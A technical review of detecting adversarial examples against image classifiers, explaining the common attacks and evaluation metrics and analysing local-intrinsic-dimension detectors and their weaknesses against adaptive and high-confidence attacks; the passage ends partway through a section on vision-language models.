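# Detecting adversarial inputs by local intrinsic dimension, explanation signals and prediction consistency

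## What an adversarial input is and what a detector must do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by a limited amount so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example by naming the animal in a photograph or marking a file as malicious or benign. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known case. It starts with a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and shifts the pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon with high confidence.

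The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every image they tried, they found a near-identical image that the network got wrong. The same altered image often fooled a second network with a different design or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one model. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that attacks on learned spam filters are older. The weakness persists: a recent theoretical paper is titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

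A detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. It works alongside the classifier and does not need the correct label. One family of detectors computes the score from the geometry of the network's internal representations around the input, another from the explanation of the prediction, and a third from the change in the prediction after a harmless edit to the input.

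### A small change and a wrong label

Write $C(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to an input $x$, and $y$ for the correct label. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$D(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad C(x') \ne y,$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two inputs are and $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Most authors also require that $C(x) = y$, so that the attacker gets no credit for a mistake the classifier makes anyway. The definition assumes that a small change under $D$ leaves the true class alone, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, spell out. Nobody can write down a formula for what a person sees in a picture, so closeness to a labelled original stands in for it. Malware is different. The altered file need not resemble the old one at all, as long as it keeps its malicious behaviour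 and passes as benign.

Most work on images uses one of three distances, and they disagree about what counts as small. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square each difference, add the squares, take the root. L∞ is the largest single difference. Take a grey image of nine pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and alter it in two ways:

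| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All nine pixels move by 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 may make the second change but not the first, and the reverse holds for an attacker who may change only one pixel. A detector's results under one distance therefore do not carry over to another. Carlini and Wagner (2016) attack under all three distances in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and concede that none matches human perception perfectly. A common budget is an L∞ distance of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each image holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74.

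### From pixels to a label, and back

A neural network turns pixels into a label layer by layer. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous one produced, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on the result. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, or its internal representation of the input. The last layer yields one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

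$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and car become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier outputs "cat".

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label little probability. Most attacks run the same machinery in the other direction. They hold the weights fixed and use the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel) to find a nearby input with a higher loss. Five attacks, or close variants of them, turn up again and again in tests of detectors:

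- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient: $x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of that kind and clips the result back into the budget after each one; projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack of its type, does much the same from random starting points.
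- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) works in L0: it repeatedly picks the pixels that do most to raise the output for the wrong class and changes those by a lot.
- *DeepFool* (2015) introduced an attack of the same name that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, by treating the boundaries between classes as flat near the current point, stepping to the nearest one and repeating.
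- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises the sum of two terms, the distance from the original and a penalty on the logits that vanishes or bottoms out once the wrong class wins.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a single weighted sum to explain how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds the products. If an attacker shifts every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $m = 0.1$ and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the sum rises by 9.6, though no value changes by more than about 3% of its range. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a much larger budget of 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A detector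 therefore cannot rely on low classifier confidence alone.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A targeted attack tries to make the model predict a specific wrong class that the attacker chooses, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and weights and can therefore compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, but can still train a substitute model, create adversarial examples for it, and use them against the target, because adversarial examples transfer between models.

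For detectors, the most important distinction is between static and adaptive attacks. A static attack targets only the classifier. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of both the classifier and the detector to search for an input that fools the classifier and keeps the detector's score low. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of any detector, a limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method but not the trained detector, and a perfect-knowledge attacker knows both.

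These terms cause confusion because "white-box" in a paper about a detector often refers only to the classifier. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019), for example, defines it as full access to the attacked classification model. An attack can be white-box in that sense and still be static. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider evaluation against static attacks to be "of very limited utility", on the old security principle that the design of a defence will not stay secret. Researchers who build detectors now largely accept this. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks can often bypass detectors that look reliable against non-adaptive ones, and tests its own method against adaptive attacks.

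Adversarial examples also differ in how firmly the classifier believes the wrong answer. The CW attack has a dial for this. Its penalty for a target class $t$ is

$$\max\big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$. The penalty keeps falling until the target's logit leads all the others by $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0$ the search stops just across the boundary, which gives a borderline example, and a large $\kappa$ gives a high-confidence adversarial example, deep inside the wrong class. Plenty of detectors catch the first kind and miss the second. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested a detector based on local intrinsic dimension on examples of varying confidence and on examples transferred from another network, and report that its signal has limited power.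 Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, found a similar weakness in two further detectors and in the simplest version of their own.

### A score, a threshold and an action

In *Learning to Verify*, for example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on adversarial examples. An input's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's predicted class. They set the threshold so that 95% of the inputs in a calibration set (legitimate inputs kept out of training) score below it. The action is to reject any input that scores above the threshold.

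Depending on the system, an operator can also send a flagged input to a human reviewer. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) suggests that a drone might return to its base, and that an online service might use the flags to identify malicious clients and block them.

Now suppose someone runs a detector on 1,000 successful adversarial examples and 1,000 legitimate inputs, with these results:

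| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 850 | 150 |
| Legitimate | 50 | 950 |

The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags, here 850/1,000 or 85%. Failed attacks are left out because the classifier still gets the altered image right, so missing them does no harm. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the detector flags, here 50/1,000 or 5%. Xu and colleagues reported roughly these rates for static attacks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, but the share of alarms that are genuine does.

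Both rates change with the threshold, so authors often report the AUC, a single number that does not depend on it. The AUC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate. *RAID* (2020) describes it as the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random legitimate one. If three adversarial inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three legitimate ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the adversarial input has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

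AUC can make a detector look much better than it is in practice, because it averages over thresholds that no operator would use. Under an adaptive CW-style attack on CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier had an AUC of 0.65, which is better than chance. But at the threshold that flags 5% of legitimate images, it caught only 2.7% of adversarial ones, so it flagged adversarial images less often than legitimate ones. This can happen when the adversarial scores cluster just under the threshold. Against adaptive PGD, the same verifier had an AUC of 0.79 and caught 39% at that threshold. However, the CW-style attack had a larger budget (an L2 distance of up to 3.0, compared with at most 1.74 under an L∞ budget of 8/255), and the verifier had trained on PGD. For a security tool, the detection rate at a low false positive rate is the first figure to look for, and *NeuroTrace* (2026) reports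 it at a 1% false positive rate for this reason.

A stricter measure evaluates the classifier and the detector as one system. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines this measure, the robust risk with detection, as a share of inputs. An input counts toward it if the system misclassifies or rejects the clean version, or if some permitted change makes the system misclassify the input without flagging it. A detector that rejects every input has a perfect detection rate but a robust risk of 100%.

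### Three guesses about what gives an adversarial example away

The first guess about how adversarial inputs differ from ordinary ones is geometric. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids. A common way to picture this part is as a curved sheet, where moving along the sheet turns one plausible photograph into another. An attacker who can adjust every pixel separately will very likely move the image off the sheet, to where no data lie. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) argue in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that the nearest neighbours of such a point come from several sheets. These neighbours would then spread out in more directions than those of an ordinary image, and local intrinsic dimension is a way to measure that spread.

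A second family of detectors examines the reasons for a prediction using attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature or neuron contributed to the output. Fidel and colleagues borrow a distinction between robust features, such as the wheels of a car, and fragile patterns that predict the label well but that a slight change can overturn. An attack with a small budget can alter the fragile patterns but not the wheels, so the prediction on an adversarial example should rely on the fragile patterns. When they plotted attributions for an image of a car that an attack had caused the model to classify as a cat, they saw a mixture of the usual car and cat patterns, though they call their interpretation speculation. Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the spread of the attribution scores, and find that it is larger on adversarial images.

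The third guess is that adversarial examples lie in unstable regions. Szegedy and colleagues described these as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) infer that random noise seldom changes the label of a natural image but can easily return an adversarial one to its correct class. Instead of noise, Xu and colleagues use squeezers, which are transformations that remove detail, such as reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing the image.

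How far to trust the third guess depends on the input's distance from the decision boundary. If the boundary between two classes is flat and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, a point at the boundary changes sides half the time and a point $2\sigma$ inside does so about 2% of the time, whether or not it is adversarial. The test therefore detects inputs near the boundary, and a high-confidence adversarial example need not be near it. The other two guesses may have a similar weakness, because the signs they rely on may belong only to the attacks people tried. Carlini and Wagner reached that view in their 2017 paper after evading all ten detectors they examined. They found that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

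### Why not just fix the classifier?

Most early attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly failed. By 2017, according to the same paper by Carlini and Wagner, no defence could do so reliably, and researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting adversarial examples instead. The main exception is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. With this method, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks. Four years later, Tramèr put the best result without extra training data at about 79%, for an L∞ budget of 4/255.

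Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's experiments, the classifier labels 93.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the verifier, which was trained on adversarial examples, labels 85.7% correctly. An attractive compromise is to use the more accurate network for the answers and the more robust one only as a check. Tramèr has proved that detection and robust classification are equally hard, up to computing time and a factor of two in the perturbation budget, but detection had seemed easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

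Xu and colleagues give another reason for detection, one that doesn't depend on it being easy. Someone attacking a malware filter may need only one file to get through, and even a strong classifier will sometimes let one pass. But the attacker usually has to search for that file, and a detector that flags the failed attempts gives the operator a chance to block the attacker before the search succeeds.

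## Measuring local intrinsic dimension

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the dimension of the data around one point, defined by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. It should be higher for an image that an attack has moved off the surface where ordinary images lie. Ma and colleagues built a detector on this idea in 2018, and several later detectors use their method with different features, models or kinds of input.

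### From the volume of a ball to a dimension

In $m$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows in proportion to $r^m$, where $r$ is its radius. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4 and the volume of a solid ball by 8. So two radii and two volumes are enough to work out the dimension:

$$\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

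We cannot measure the volume of the curved region where images lie, so we count the images in it. Suppose that 10 images lie within some distance of a point and 40 lie within twice that distance. The estimated dimension is then $m = \ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$, as if the images lay on a two-dimensional surface. If the count rises from 10 to 320 instead, $m = 5$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but $m$ depends only on the directions in which its neighbours lie.

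For the exact definition, let $F(r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance $r$ of the point $x$. Put $F$ in place of the volume and let the two radii approach each other:

$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln\big(F((1+\epsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\epsilon)} = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

The LID at $x$ is the limit of $r\,F'(r)/F(r)$ as $r$ tends to 0. For example, if $F(r) = c\,r^m$ near $x$, then $F'(r) = c\,m\,r^{m-1}$ and the quotient is $m$. Real data rarely spread out so evenly, so the LID of a real image is usually not a whole number.

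LID differs from density because multiplying every distance by ten lowers the density but leaves the LID unchanged. Ma and colleagues give an example of two points with the same mean distance to their 50 neighbours (0.19) and the same estimated density (0.92), but with estimated LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

### Estimating it from a few distances

In practice $F$ is unknown, and all there is to work with is the distances $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_k$ from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in some sample. The standard estimator assumes that $F$ follows a power law, $F(r) \propto r^m$, out to the farthest of these neighbours. (Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the smallest and largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this.) Each distance then has probability density $m\,r^{m-1}/r_k^m$, and the log-likelihood of all $k$ distances is

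$$k \ln m + (m-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k} - k \ln r_k.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $k/m + \sum \ln(r_i/r_k) = 0$, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

In words: divide each distance by the largest, average the logarithms, flip the sign and take the reciprocal. Here are two examples with $k = 4$:

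| Distances | Logarithms of the ratios | Average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.386, −0.693, −0.288, 0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
| 3.4, 3.7, 3.9, 4.0 | −0.163, −0.078, −0.025, 0 | −0.066 | 15 |

The second estimate is high because the neighbours are all about equally far away. That is typical of high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface.

The same arithmetic shows why leaving the sheet should raise the estimate. If an attacker lifts the point whose neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 straight off the sheet by 5, the distances become 5.1, 5.4, 5.8 and 6.4 by Pythagoras, and the estimate rises from 1.7 to about 8. If the attacker lifts the point by only 1, the estimate rises only to 2.1. The increase depends on the size of the change relative to the distances between neighbours.

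The estimate is also noisy. Its variance is roughly the square of the true dimension divided by the number of neighbours, according to *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2022). With 20 neighbours, the standard deviation is therefore about 22% of the true dimension, or 0.4 for a dimension of 1.7 and 3.4 for a dimension of 15. The error is largest for high values, which adversarial examples are supposed to have.

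Some versions of the formula divide by $k-1$ instead of $k$, which changes the two estimates above to 1.3 and 11, so thresholds do not carry over between versions. The formula also divides by zero if all $k$ distances are equal, which is a real risk with the yes-or-no features common in malware detection.

### The 2018 detector, step by step

The detector of Ma and colleagues does not put a threshold on a single LID estimate. It computes one estimate per layer of the classifier and learns how to combine them. The training procedure is as follows:

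1. Take a minibatch of 100 legitimate images that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Attack each image to get 100 adversarial copies. Separately, add random noise to each original to get 100 noisy copies, with noise of the same size as the attack's change.
3. Run all 300 images through the classifier and record the activations at every layer.
4. At each layer, measure the L2 distance from each image's activations to those of the legitimate images in the minibatch. Keep the $k$ smallest distances and compute the LID estimate.
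5. Represent each image by its list of estimates. The CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers if pooling, dropout and the input itself count as layers, so each image becomes 26 numbers.
6. Repeat for the other minibatches, then fit a logistic regression that separates the adversarial copies from the legitimate and noisy images.

Logistic regression gives each layer a weight, adds up the weighted estimates and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. To score a new input, the detector compares it with a minibatch of legitimate training images in the same way. Training includes the noisy copies because a classifier should tolerate random noise, so the detector should not flag a photograph just for being grainy.

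Ma and colleagues chose $k$ by trying values from 10 upwards and keeping the one with the best AUC, averaged over all the attacks. This gave 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 30 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They compared the detector with a combination of two older signals. One is kernel density, an estimate of how crowded the data are around an input. The other is Bayesian uncertainty, which is how much the prediction varies when dropout randomly switches off parts of the network. The AUCs on CIFAR-10 were:

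| Attack | LID, trained on the same attack | LID, trained on FGSM only | Density and uncertainty, trained on the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.704 |
| BIM, stopped at the first wrong label | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.813 |
| BIM, run for 50 steps | 0.998 | 0.916 | 0.989 |
| JSMA | 0.959 | 0.899 | 0.889 |
| CW | 0.989 | 0.933 | 0.938 |

LID also beat the combination on every attack on MNIST and SVHN, with AUCs from 0.876 to 0.998. All of these attacks were static. The weakest results in the table are not very good. At an AUC of 0.824, a legitimate image scores higher than an adversarial one in more than one pair out of six.

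The middle column matters most to an operator, who cannot know which attack to train on. A detector trained only on FGSM, the simplest of the attacks, did better on three of the others than on FGSM. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties. The uncertainty signal transferred much less reliably. When they trained it on FGSM and tested it on the 50-step BIM attack, its AUC was 0.027, so it ranked nearly every adversarial image as less suspicious than nearly every legitimate one. This is probably because 50 steps carry the image far past the decision boundary, where dropout hardly changes the prediction.

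### Which layers carry the signal

Ma and colleagues found that the convolutional layers were almost no help in detecting CW examples on CIFAR-10. The difference in scores appeared in the fully connected layers near the end of the network and was largest in the last one, the softmax layer, where legitimate and noisy images had nearly identical scores and adversarial images scored clearly higher.

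The measurement may not be very local. In theory, LID is a limit as the radius shrinks to zero, but the detector's neighbourhood includes 20 of the 100 images available. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a minibatch holds about ten images of each, and the 20 nearest neighbours cannot all belong to the same class.

At the softmax layer, each image is a list of ten probabilities. A confidently labelled cat has about ten other cats very close to it, and its next ten neighbours, from other classes, are all about 1.41 away. Half of the ratios $r_i/r_k$ are then close to zero, so the estimate is very low. An image halfway between cat and dog is about 0.71 away from both the ten cats and the ten dogs, so all the ratios are close to 1 and the estimate is very high. This suggests that the score at the last layer mostly measures how undecided the classifier is. Ma and colleagues do not describe it this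 way, and the other layers contribute too, but it would explain several of the results below.

The small minibatch also makes each estimate less stable. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the logistic regression more than makes up for it. Minibatches of 1,000 gave a higher peak AUC but required more computation.

### Does a bigger change mean a higher dimension?

The 2018 paper offers an intuition for why LID should rise, and no proof. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to supply the missing theory. They consider three points: a legitimate input $a$, its altered version $b$, and some other legitimate input $c$. Let $r_a$ and $r_c$ be the distances from $b$ to $a$ and to $c$, so that $r_a$ is the size of the change, and let $F_b(r)$ be the share of the data within distance $r$ of $b$. If $r_a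 < r_c$, then for large enough samples and a small positive number $\eta$,

$$\frac{\ln\big(F_b(r_c)/F_b(r_a)\big)}{\ln(r_c/r_a + \eta)} \;\le\; \mathrm{LID}(b) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\big(F_b(r_c)/F_b(r_a)\big)}{\ln(r_c/r_a - \eta)}.$$

Apart from $\eta$, this is the ball formula again, with one ball around $b$ that reaches the original and a larger one that reaches the other input. As the attacker moves $b$ further from the original, $r_a$ approaches $r_c$ and the denominators shrink, which raises both bounds.

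But the numerator also changes. If the data around $b$ filled $m$ dimensions evenly, the quotient would stay at $m$ no matter how far $b$ had moved, so the inequality alone does not imply that larger changes raise LID. Whether they do depends on how the data lie around the altered point, and the evidence for this is experimental. Weerasinghe and colleagues moved 50 images from MNIST and 50 from CIFAR-10 in the direction given by a gradient attack, and found that the bounds and the estimate all rose with the size of the move.

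However, some of these moves were large, up to 2.5 times the distance between the original and the reference image. The bounds become numerically unstable for very small moves, and Weerasinghe and colleagues set that case aside, arguing that an attack has to be large enough to change the prediction. But successful attacks can be very small. The CW examples of Ma and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of only 0.37, while two different photographs are typically many times further apart. The experiment therefore supports LID as a sign of large changes to the pixels, but provides much weaker evidence for subtle changes, which a detector has a chance of detecting only after the network's layers have amplified them.

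### Keeping the distances apart

The LID estimator compresses $k$ distances into one number, and very different neighbourhoods can end up with the same one. The distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7, and so do the distances 0.375, 4, 4 and 4, because only the product of the ratios matters. Lorenz and colleagues suggest keeping the terms separate. Their method, multiLID, represents an input at each layer by the vector

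$$\left(-\ln\frac{r_1}{r_k},\; -\ln\frac{r_2}{r_k},\; \dots,\; -\ln\frac{r_k}{r_k}\right).$$

The two neighbourhoods above become (1.39, 0.69, 0.29, 0) and (2.37, 0, 0, 0), which are easy to tell apart. With 13 layers and $k = 20$, each input has 260 features. Lorenz and colleagues also replace the logistic regression with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and can detect patterns that a weighted sum cannot.

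They tested it on FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, CW and AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks run one after another. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the AUC was 1.00 for every attack. Plain LID did far worse on the two attacks that look for the smallest possible change:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
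| DeepFool | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| CW | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

These are AUCs for plain LID on the residual networks that Lorenz and colleagues used. The sharp drop on the larger datasets fits the account of the last layers above. With 100 classes and a minibatch of 100, an image shares the minibatch with an average of one other image from its class, so nearly all the neighbours of an ordinary image are far away too. Its LID is therefore already high, and a borderline image no longer stands out.

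The choice of layers mattered about as much as the new features. When Lorenz and colleagues took activations from the ends of the large convolutional blocks, as an earlier study had done, plain LID had an AUC of 0.81 on CW examples from CIFAR-10. When they took the last activation in each smaller block instead, the AUC rose to 0.99.

Despite perfect scores, Lorenz and colleagues "do not claim to have solved the actual problem". They trained and tested on one attack at a time, with fixed settings, and none of the attacks was adaptive. The test sets were also small, with at most 400 legitimate images for each attack. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 400 images, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%.

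Their transfer tests also weaken the encouraging result from 2018. On CIFAR-10, a plain LID detector using logistic regression and trained on FGSM had an AUC of 0.50 on every other attack, no better than chance. A random forest raised the average to 0.77, but reached only 0.53 on ImageNet. The logistic regression trained on DeepFool had an AUC of 0.003 on PGD on ImageNet, so the pattern it had learned was reversed for that attack. The two studies used different networks and layers, and Ma and colleagues rescaled their test data to fit the training data, which may have helped. Still, these results make it hard to argue that all attacks affect LID in the same way. MultiLID transferred well between similar attacks, such as PGD and BIM, but failed to transfer between some others, such as FGSM and CW on ImageNet.

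### Confident examples pass as clean

Ma and colleagues did try an adaptive attack. They took the CW objective and added a penalty on the LID estimate, so that the search minimised

$$\|x - x'\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell(\mathrm{LID}(x'))\big),$$

where the first $\ell$ is the usual penalty for failing to fool the classifier, the second is the penalty for a high LID just before the softmax layer, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. They ran it on 1,000 images from each dataset. Against the full detector it failed every time. Against a simpler detector that used only one layer, it failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. They concluded that knowing about LID does not help the attacker.

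Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, interpreted the same numbers as a sign that the attack was broken. This version of CW can change the image without limit, so it should eventually succeed on every input, even if it has to turn one picture into another. When it fails, the search has got stuck (a later section explains why failed attacks generally prove little). This happens because the gradient shows how to lower the LID with respect to the image's current nearest neighbours, but others replace them as the image changes. Following the gradient therefore does not lead towards a set of neighbours that would give a low score.

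Athalye and colleagues then evaded the detector with a static attack, generating high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone. They kept each example within an L∞ distance of 0.015, or about four brightness steps out of 255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The LID detector flagged only 3% of these examples, compared with 2% of unmodified images, so about 95 of every 100 images became undetected errors. However, Ma and colleagues presented LID as a way to study adversarial examples and told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence.

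Confidence makes such a difference because it changes how far an example is from its neighbours. A borderline example ($\kappa = 0$) is like the image halfway between cat and dog, equally far from two groups of neighbours. A high-confidence example (large $\kappa$) has ten dog images close by and everything else far away, like a real photograph of a dog.

This does not explain why Ma and colleagues detected the 50-step BIM attack with an AUC of 0.998, since that attack also overshoots the boundary. The size of the change may explain the difference. Their BIM examples had moved by an average L2 distance of 3.39, whereas an L∞ budget of 0.015 allows at most 0.83 on a CIFAR-10 image. If size is the reason, the detector catches examples that are either close to the boundary or heavily altered, and misses those that overshoot the boundary with only a small change.

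A natural response is to train the detector on high-confidence examples. Lu and colleagues tested this with the CW attack at five settings of $\kappa$. In one experiment, they trained a separate detector for each setting and tested it on the same setting, which is about as favourable to the detector as a test can be. In another, they trained a single detector on all five settings together. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

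| $\kappa$ | AUC, same setting | Detection rate, same setting | Detection rate, all settings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 43% | 43% |
| 30 | 0.83 | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.83 | 40% | 42% |

Matching the training data to the attack helps a little. The AUC of 0.83 is far better than what Athalye and colleagues saw, but the detector still misses more than half of the confident examples. Training on all five settings together is worse, because it halves the detection rate on borderline examples and barely improves it on the others. This suggests that the two kinds of example do not share a pattern that a weighted sum of LID estimates can express. A random forest might do better, but nobody in these studies tried one on mixed confidence levels.

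Lu and colleagues found that detection was also weaker against the elastic-net attack, a variant of CW that additionally penalises the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. Even at $\kappa = 0$ on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on this attack caught 43% or 65% of the examples, depending on the rule for choosing among candidate images, compared with 89% for CW.

Finally, they made adversarial examples on a different network and transferred them to the target. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught between 1% and 18% of the CW examples, but there was little to detect because most of them had not fooled the target. It still labelled 96% of them correctly at $\kappa = 0$ and 84% at $\kappa = 40$. The MNIST results are more informative because, at $\kappa = 40$, the target labelled only 5% of the transferred CW examples correctly. The detector caught 36% of them, so an attacker with no access to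 the classifier's weights could get most of these images past both the classifier and the detector.

### Gradients in place of activations

Newer work applies LID to other quantities and other kinds of model. In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) apply it to the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, usually only those of the last layer. This gradient shows how training would adjust the weights in response to a given input. They expect the gradients of adversarial inputs to have a lower intrinsic dimension than those of natural ones, the opposite of the 2018 result. They argue that adversarial examples sit in sharp, narrow valleys of the loss, which force the gradients into a few directions.

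To test an input, the detector adds its gradient to a reference set of gradients from legitimate images and estimates the dimension again. It flags the input if the result falls outside the normal range for legitimate inputs. On CIFAR-10, Razmjoo and colleagues report detection rates of 96.4% for FGSM, 100% for PGD, 98.4% for BIM, 92.7% for DeepFool and 100% for CW. On COCO, a set of more complex photographs, the rates were between 85.4% and 95.3%. They also tested AutoAttack on SVHN. They did not test adaptive attacks, which they leave to future work.

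These figures are hard to rely on because the normal range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the values for 1,000 legitimate images, which excludes a fifth of those images. Unless something else corrects for this, the false positive rate will be around 20%, which is too high for most uses.

The second, more basic problem is that the loss, and therefore the gradient, depends on the correct label, which the method as described uses even for the test input. For the last layer, the gradient for class $j$ is $(p_j - 1)\,h$ if $j$ is the correct class and $p_j\,h$ otherwise, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability and $h$ is the layer's input. If an attack lowers the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.01, the factor for that class changes from −0.01 to −0.99, becoming about a hundred times larger in size. So the gradient already indicates whether the classifier is wrong. A defender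 who knew the correct label would not need a detector. Without that label, the defender would have to use the predicted one, which could remove much of the difference.

Razmjoo and colleagues also describe a version that classifies whole batches. A central server receives gradients from several clients that train a shared model, and looks for clients whose gradients have an unusual dimension. Relying on labels is less of a problem there because the clients have labelled data. In a simulation with one honest client and four malicious ones using FGSM, PGD, BIM and DeepFool, accuracy on SVHN was over 95%.

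### Models that match images with text

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies LID to vision-language models, which place images and captions in a common space so that matching pairs lie close together. The models include CLIP, which encodes the image and the text separately, and ALBEF and TCL, which also merge the two into a joint representation. *GeoDetect* compares layer-wise LID with three simpler scores computed on the image encoder's output: the average distance to the nearest neighbours, kernel density, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average of the data relative to the data's spread in each direction.

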